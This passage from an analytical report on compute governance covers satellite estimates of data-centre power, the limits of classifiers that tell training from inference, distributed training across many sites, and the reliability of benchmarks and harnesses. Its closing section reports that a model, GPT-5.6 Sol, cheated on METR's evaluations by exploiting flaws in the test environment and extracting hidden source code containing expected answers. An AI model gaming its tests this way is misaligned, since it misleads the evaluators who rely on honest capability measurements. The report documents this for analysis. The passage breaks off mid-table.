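IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A cooling unit's capacity depends on its type and on features such as the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst can measure these features on images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. Calculating the capacity from the towers' water flow, which was listed in a permit, gave almost the same figure.

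Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be as much as double, or as little as half, what Epoch AI's model predicts. At sites where Epoch AI had another estimate, for example from a known number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same values, so the error at a new site could easily be larger. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

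Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

### From power to computing capacity

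The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI usually has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's list of the largest sites with figures for two smaller sites, from its *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is the second column divided by the first.

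| Site and chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Omaha, Nebraska (Google) | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

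A megawatt at Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger, so an analyst who compared the US and China by electrical power alone would considerably overestimate China's relative computing capacity. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building. The table supports their point about chip type, because its computing figures depend on information from sources other than the images.

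The relationship between a site's power and its computing capacity also changes over time, because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that each megawatt at the largest sites provides about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. Analysts can correct for this if they know roughly which chips a company is buying.

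### Power supply and heat

Analysts can check the cooling estimate against substations, generators and permits. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources that put the total power of each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. At xAI's first Memphis site, the Federation of American Scientists compared a new substation with an older one of similar size and inferred that the new one would supply about 150 MW, in line with the local utility's announcement. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

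All of these figures describe capacity. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Utilities measure consumption directly, so a government can get far better data from its own grid operators than from satellites, but it has no such access to a rival's grid.

Measuring heat is mostly another way of measuring power, with less evidence that it works. Ansari writes that infrared sensors can detect undeclared data centres from their heat. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research, but notes that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can produce thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. Without published error rates, a warm roof is better evidence that a building is running than of how much computing it does. Ordinary satellite images can sometimes also show that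 a building is running. Epoch AI judged one of the Horinger buildings to be operational partly because coloured traces in a satellite image suggested that its cooling fans were turning.

### How small a training run can be

Whether an outsider could notice a particular training run depends on its size. Take chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100, and suppose that they run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs

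10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run needs about 45 MW.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Comparable facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | A little over half of Stargate Abilene's IT power |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | Nearly half of the planned Ajman site |
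| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | One data hall at Ajman |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | A tenth of a data hall |

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. A data centre just large enough for a run at the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall slightly below that range. The 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would have needed only about 23 MW by the same calculation. A run at the EU threshold could fit in an ordinary commercial building, and a run at 10^24 FLOP draws too little power to stand out even in a utility's records.

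Efficiency gains move a given capability down this table. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of three each year, the power it needs falls from 45 MW to 0.45 MW in about four years. If chips' performance per watt also kept improving by a factor of 1.4 each year, the power needed would fall to about 0.1 MW in the same time.

A small run is also easy to overlook inside a large site. Colossus 2 has the capacity of nearly 1.5 million H100s, so a 10^26 FLOP run would occupy about 2% of it for 90 days. An outsider who knew the site's power use to within 10% could not detect it.

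Epoch AI has not catalogued every large data centre. Its database covers 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, and in December 2026 it estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. If the missing capacity uses the same power per unit of computing capacity, it amounts to about 18 GW, with a range of 4 to 37 GW. Most of it is probably ordinary capacity that Epoch AI has not yet catalogued, but even 4 GW would be enough for more than 80 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

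Remote sensing is much more useful for monitoring a relative threshold, which applies to the largest developers, than an absolute one. The largest developers need sites that are hard to miss, and those sites are getting bigger. Preventing a fixed capability from spreading requires finding progressively smaller groups of chips, and satellites and power estimates soon stop helping.

### How training differs from inference

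Even a perfect estimate of a site's power would not show what its chips are doing. Ansari points out that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Distinguishing training from inference is even harder, because both use the same chips to run the same models.

Training draws power in a distinctive, repeating pattern. Each step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the parameters. Power draw dips briefly during the update, when the chips mostly move numbers in and out of memory. Training on a passage uses roughly three times as much energy as a single forward pass over it. Inference has only forward passes, and its load rises and falls with user demand.

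Training and serving a model also produce different network traffic. Chips training a model together have to exchange large volumes of corrections, whereas a group of chips serving a language model mainly needs to receive requests and send back text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to restrict what chips can do. A group of perhaps 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough for answering users but too slow for the group to join a larger training run efficiently.

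Training and inference also fill memory differently. During training, a chip holds its share of the parameters, the corrections to them, and the optimiser's running records. During inference, it holds the parameters and a cache of the text so far, which grows as a conversation gets longer.

No single measurement reliably separates training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured how much calculation an H100 did for each byte it moved from memory, across 286 setups that involved no training. The ratio was within the range for training in 35% of them. They concluded that a monitor needs to look at how several measurements change over time.

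### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

RL alternates between inference, in which the model generates attempts, and training on those attempts. Inference takes a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every attempt, and 57% if it trains on only one in four.

Writing takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations, because a model writes one token after another and its chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If the chips did a third as many operations per second while writing as while updating the model, the two phases would take equally long even if the developer discarded none of what the model wrote.

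If RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, generating the model's attempts at tasks would account for 12–29% of all training operations. A monitor could easily mistake this work for answering customers. Generating synthetic data adds to the problem because it also uses only forward passes.

For example, the hypothetical model from the discussion of legal counts used 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP under the EU's rules. Of that, 2.5 × 10^25 went to writing synthetic data, generating attempts and scoring them, all of which is technically inference. A monitor that labelled every operation correctly would therefore report 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, 23% less than the EU's count. A better classifier would not fix this, because the EU's count includes work that is physically the same as using a model.

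### How well classifiers work

Researchers have built classifiers that identify what a chip is doing from its physical behaviour. All of them need some access to the hardware or its records, so they can't help an analyst who has only satellite images. Ansari cites earlier classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power use and network traffic from a cooperative computing centre.

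Rahman and Tajdari used on-chip telemetry, which consists of readings such as power, temperature and memory use that NVIDIA chips already provide. They sampled nine of these readings once a second on nine types of chip, in 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On types of chip that were not in its training data, its accuracy was above 99% for undisguised workloads.

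Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that involved no training. If it performed equally well in a data centre with 10,000 servers that only answered users, it would flag about 300 of them each time it sampled them all. Repeated sampling would remove some of these false alarms, but not those caused by normal work that resembles training. Accuracy also fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads of kinds that were not in the classifier's training data.

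The tests used at most eight chips at a time, and the largest model in training had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect bigger runs to be easier to recognise because so many chips have to communicate. Their results with several chips were better than those with one, but nobody has confirmed this for a run on tens of thousands of chips.

Another weakness of on-chip readings is that they reach the monitor through software the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current sensor around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 open language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. An inspector could own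 and control such a sensor, but would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuing presence at the site.

Neither study included RL. Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs covered ordinary supervised training, fine-tuning and disguised versions of these, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only fine-tuning. The omission matters particularly for the current sensor, because the parameter update was the clearest sign of training and every training sample contained at least one complete update. An RL system can spend much longer than five seconds generating attempts before updating its parameters. A classifier would probably label those periods as inference, but this has not been tested, so the accuracy figures apply only to older kinds of training.

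Alternatively, the chip itself could count operations. H100s already have counters that do this, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging and an operator could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Secure counters would give a trustworthy total for each chip, but working out how many of those operations were for training would still require a classifier.

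### Totals without purposes

Total chips and total power stay more reliable than any estimate of a particular training run. Pre-training, RL, synthetic data and long answers all use the same hardware, so a company can move compute from one to another without changing the total. The total limits how much computation the company can do. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform at most about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, however its operator divided the work. The total also limits how many copies of a model a company can run, which matters more as models use more computation for each answer.

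But a ceiling that high is consistent with one enormous pre-training run, 46 runs at the US threshold, or no training at all. The physical evidence often doesn't identify the developer either. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, and AI companies that rent computing capacity often keep the details secret.

A company's total computing capacity can be a poor guide to the size of its training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It rented this capacity from other companies and disclosed the figures itself. Capacity roughly tripled during 2025, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released that year, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. An analyst who measured OpenAI's power use exactly would have known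 that the company was growing quickly, but not how much of the new capacity went to training, to experiments or to answering ChatGPT's users.

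## Training spread over many sites

When developers trained each large model at one site, the capacity of a company's largest site limited the size of its largest training run. Newer methods remove that limit by letting developers train one model across distant sites.

### Why chips normally sit together

In a large run, many copies of the model train at once, each on its own group of chips and its own share of the data. At each step, every copy computes a correction to every parameter. The system averages these corrections and applies the result to all the copies, which keeps them identical. No copy can start the next step until the slowest one has sent its corrections.

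This arrangement needs very fast connections and is easily interrupted. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) notes that one failed chip can stall the whole system. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours.

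Distance makes the exchange much slower. Suppose that several sites train a model with 100 billion parameters and store each correction in 2 bytes. Each exchange then involves

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB = 1,600 gigabits

and over a connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) it takes

1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds

If a training step takes 10 seconds and each exchange of corrections between sites takes 160 seconds, exchanging after every step leaves the chips idle 94% of the time. Exchanging only once every 500 steps reduces the idle time to about 3%, because the chips work for 5,000 seconds between exchanges.

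### How DiLoCo works

Exchanging less often changes what the model learns, so the sites need a training method designed for it. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It repeats a cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy independently for a fixed number of steps.
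3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the cycle began.
4. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared model. The update usually includes momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier cycles.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and starts again.

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges because they learn from different data, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. This problem generally grows with more sites and longer gaps between exchanges.

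Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the time sites spend waiting. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends one at a time while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets each site work at its own speed. A central program merges the fragments that have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later.

Compression reduces the amount of data that sites exchange. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each site send only 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Sending all 4,096 as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take 146 times as much data. Each site saved what it had not sent and added most of it to its next update. In the 100-billion-parameter example, which uses 16-bit numbers, the same compression would cut the exchange from 160 seconds to about 2.

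### The cost in quality

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compares DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The DiLoCo copies synchronised every 30 steps. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. With two copies, its loss was 0.7% higher for the smallest model and 0.1% lower for the largest, and it remained lower in test runs at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

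Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a loss 1.1% higher can mean a lot of wasted compute. Judging by how much the ordinary models in the same experiment improved with size, the eight-copy method wasted about a fifth of its compute at 2.4 billion parameters and nearly half at 90 million. The trend favours large models, although the experiment never went beyond eight copies.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues also used eight copies. Their 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and the two methods were equally close on images. The benchmark results came from real training runs, but the hardware failures were simulated. At the failure rate expected for 1.2 million chips, the decoupled system used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary system that can drop failed chips and continue.

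### What developers have trained

The table lists four runs that used physically separate sites. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Sites or participants | Connection | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| Google test run (2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 Gbps | Not published |
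| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 at a time | 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 Gbps up | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | Internet, mostly consumer chips | 2.6 × 10^22 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google's training run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation of eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for the conventional method.

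Covenant-72B shows how much training over the internet has improved. Its participants, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds synchronising, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, which trained a model one seventh the size, the figure was 82%.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, but Meta had used nearly twice as many tokens. Rahman, who built a simulation of distributed training, thinks the result supports the simulation's predictions at this scale. But the comparison is weak evidence of how much quality is lost by training over many sites, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant's developers had better-filtered text to train on. Better data alone could have made up for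 a substantial loss, and nobody has trained a model of this size both ways on the same data. Another internet run, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored 24% on MMLU at the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested, no better than guessing.

Lidin and colleagues call their training run the largest collaborative run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes this and says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in 2025, but its announcement doesn't include a compute figure.

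Training runs over the internet use far less compute than frontier runs. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute at the EU's threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used about 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. Compute for the largest internet run grew eightfold in the roughly fifteen months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or a little over fivefold a year. Frontier pre-training compute was growing at roughly the same pace, so there is no sign from these two runs that the gap is closing.

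### Reinforcement learning over the internet

RL is easier to spread over distant sites than pre-training is. A chip generating attempts needs a recent copy of the model, but it exchanges nothing with other sites until it sends back the finished text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up tens of kilobytes, compared with 200 GB for the example model's parameters. Generating attempts takes between a quarter and about half of RL's operations, so developers could move a large part of the work to other sites with little communication beyond sending out updated parameters from time to time.

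The results so far are less encouraging than the calculations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) discusses INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained with RL over a decentralised network. Independent tests suggested that it performed worse than the model it started from. The network may not be the cause, because the same tests found problems with RL methods more generally.

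### Company networks and volunteer networks

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which a single organisation coordinates distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the chips and no central body is in charge. Policy discussions often confuse the two. Both use methods like DiLoCo, but they pose different problems for monitors.

Large companies already train frontier models across multiple sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes an industry analyst who says Microsoft has signed deals worth over $10 billion for fibre to connect its data centres. Companies link their sites mainly because it's hard to get enough electricity in one place.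 Kryś and colleagues say the largest runs already needed well over 100 MW in 2025 and cite projections of 5 GW or more by 2030.

Single sites are still getting bigger. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10 GW run over about a dozen sites, but Epoch AI expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first.

An outsider can still see each of a company's sites. The likely mistake is to treat them as separate when they are working together. Ten linked sites that could each perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days could together perform nearly 10^28 in that time, so the analyst needs to know which sites the company has connected and how well. Fibre contracts may show this, and a regulator can ask the company.

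Organisers of volunteer networks, by contrast, recruit in public and often publish the finished model. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain, where its developers could count at least 70 of them, so an outsider could learn more about that run than about most commercial ones. Stopping a run is harder, because participants in a fully decentralised network would coordinate directly and a regulator would have no company to fine or server to shut down.

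Existing networks haven't reached that point. Covenant-72B relied on a validator program to choose which contributions to accept, and on Cloudflare, a commercial company, for storage. An authority could have intervened through either one. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network was fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for it.

Volunteer networks are also very small. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Pluralis-8B, which divides the model among participants so that ordinary graphics cards can take part. The run's total compute, spread over 40 days, equals the output of about 19 H100s at 40% utilisation. Folding@home, a volunteer project for biological simulations, once combined about 280,000 graphics chips, with a total peak speed of just over 10^18 FLOP per second. That is roughly 1,000 H100s, compared with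 nearly 1.5 million at Colossus 2. Kryś and colleagues caution that such figures don't carry over directly to AI training, and consumer chips have become faster since. A volunteer network would still need to grow enormously to threaten a relative threshold.

A training run is hardest to monitor when the developer controls many small sites and wants to hide it. Rahman's simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could in principle exceed existing compute thresholds using clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though costs would rise steeply for larger runs. The simulation is based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and its largest cases extrapolate to up to 250 times as many. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

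The simulation also implies that training across many sites produces a worse model for the same number of operations. In its largest case, the sites perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to produce a model that a well-designed run in one place could match with about 2 × 10^25. Counting operations would therefore overstate the compute needed to reach this model's capability by a factor of about twelve.

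### What monitors lose and what they keep

Spreading training over many sites makes the single large site a weaker signal. A 45 MW run is conspicuous in one building but much less so when divided among twenty. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical argument against compute governance, because if these methods keep improving, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training physically.

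That seems too pessimistic about the largest companies, whose individual sites are growing even as the companies link them together. It is more plausible for a fixed threshold, because a given capability needs fewer and fewer chips, and a developer can divide those chips into smaller groups.

The total number of chips a developer uses remains a good signal. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but doesn't reduce how much they need, so export controls remain useful. Spreading a run over many sites usually takes more chips, because some of the work is wasted. Total electricity use doesn't fall either, though small loads at many addresses are harder to add up. Company records may become more useful, since a developer with many sites has more leases, purchases and staff to account for. Barnett says that most of the world's AI computing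 capacity is still in relatively few large data centres. But counts of data-centre chips leave out volunteer networks that run on consumer graphics cards.

### Limits on small clusters and other responses

Inspectors have to watch small clusters if those clusters can work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. They argue that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford this, even if it cost 30% more than using one site.

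The simplest response is to register smaller clusters. The 2023 US executive order called for reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists later proposals that would license or monitor clusters of about 1,000, 100 or 16 H100s. Barnett notes that lower limits make monitoring harder and more intrusive. Two ordinary servers would reach a limit of 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to deal with universities and small companies as well as large data centres.

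Existing rules and proposals define a cluster only by its computing speed. Rahman would also require registration for clusters with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. DiLoCo normally needs a full copy of the model at every site, so a site's memory restricts how large a model it can train. Under the memory limit, a developer using unregistered clusters would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. The limit would also make such a run easier to discover, but wouldn't prevent it.

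Rahman expects the memory limit to burden few others, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB. But the newest NVIDIA chips in Rahman's hardware list have 192 GB each, so a server with eight of them exceeds the limit. It also exceeds the limit on computing speed, because it is as fast as about 18 H100s. A memory limit therefore has to rise as chips improve, or it will cover a growing number of ordinary users, but raising it would let unregistered sites train larger models.

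Rahman rates this and five other responses as follows. The ratings are one researcher's judgement and have not been tested.

| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
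| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

A registry works well against this kind of training because a run spread over many sites needs more chips in total. But today's chips can't report their location securely, and many older ones could never be updated to do so. Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, and more sites mean more employees who might report the operation. However, an employee of a hostile government has little protection.

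Governments could also restrict the connections between chips, as in Scher and Thiergart's idea of small groups of chips with fast internal connections and slow external ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the long-term value of such limits "increasingly questionable", because distributed training needs less and less bandwidth, and recommends using them only alongside measures that track total compute. Rahman is more optimistic and writes that restricting fast connections to approved groups of chips would block the communication DiLoCo depends on. This is hard to reconcile with DiLoCo's main advantage, its ability to work over slow connections. An effective restriction would have to cover slow links too, which would interfere with ordinary uses such as answering customers.

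Barnett's plan for restraining AI development would go further and restrict research that advances distributed training. This would slow the loss of single-site training as a signal, but it would also affect work that companies do for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Google, for example, developed Decoupled DiLoCo largely to keep training going when chips fail and to use spare and older chips in different places.

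## Published capability results

Tests of a finished model should be less sensitive to training methods than compute totals. If a developer moves compute from pre-training to RL, or spreads a run over ten sites, a test still measures what the resulting model can do. Analysts therefore need test scores to update their estimates of how much capability a given amount of compute implies as methods improve. But what a given test score implies about capability also changes, sometimes faster than what a given amount of compute implies.

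A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. To run one, a tester connects the model to a program called a harness, which presents the tasks, carries out the model's actions and determines what the model can remember between them. Analysts track progress by plotting the best scores against release dates. The plot is informative only if the tasks, marking and harness stay comparable, better models still have room to score higher, and companies let somebody test their best models. In 2026, each of these conditions failed for at least one prominent test.

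### Tests that run out of room

Most tests distinguish between models only over a limited range. Epoch AI describes this with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability here means a model's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled and regularly updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on that test. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on the first ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which scores rise more slowly with capability.

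The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year, so they would cover that range in under a year on ARC-AGI and a little over two years on WeirdML. This fits the observation in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, when the test launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

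The two scores come from different sets of problems. The 2025 model was tested on the original 50, and Astra on the 43 in a corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the answer key is faulty, so the corrections may account for part of the rise. But about half of the rise would remain even if errors were as common in Tier 4 and every one had caused a correct answer from the 2025 model to be marked wrong.

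The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 5% to 97.6% would take about 32 index points, or two years at the recent pace. Either FrontierMath has a steeper curve, or mathematical ability has improved faster than general capability.

A test can also stop being informative while scores are still well below 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix. The audit examined the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug could therefore be marked wrong on about a sixth of the test. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI stopped treating the test as a useful measure of coding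 ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

Newer tests don't necessarily take longer to saturate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that models might handle tasks that take people more than 7 minutes by 2028, and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. Within months, Astra came close to saturating their tasks, so they could only estimate that its limit was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Ord's laboratory cycle would improve immediate answers in this way, but so would a larger model.

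### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so a typical person doesn't score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

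ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two sets of scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sets come from the same model, and only the harness differs.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
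| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. Astra's score varies greatly with the amount of computation it uses for reasoning under the Standard harness, but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter, where runs also cost less.

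OpenAI had explained the likely reason two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again after every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, changing both settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth.

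Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and that the outlet's own coverage made the same mistake. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's score. The harness therefore doesn't account for all of Astra's improvement, and mainly affects how close the model appears to be to a perfect score.

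Both figures are useful for monitoring. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because it tests every model under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what customers can do with Astra, since OpenAI uses the same two features in its own products. But even with an unchanged harness, scores aren't fully comparable over time. OpenAI now trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning puts them at a disadvantage that older models didn't have.

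Older results may also have understated what models could do. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, claims that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model with an official score of 30.16%, reached 99.95% with Strands Agents' harness. This is a vendor's unverified claim about its own product. If it is correct, a model released in July could already do what Astra seemed to achieve first in September. Caparelli Piochi argues that a fixed inference budget can also hide a model's ability.

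### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, designed a measure with no maximum score, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs a model six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes humans. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

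Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's time horizon chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it widely. Horizons doubled about every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

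A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR had a limited number of long tasks to measure it with. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The uncertainty was already large below 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12.0 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Those bounds are three and a half doublings apart, or about 14 months of progress at the recent rate.

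Cheating caused even more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated three horizons from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
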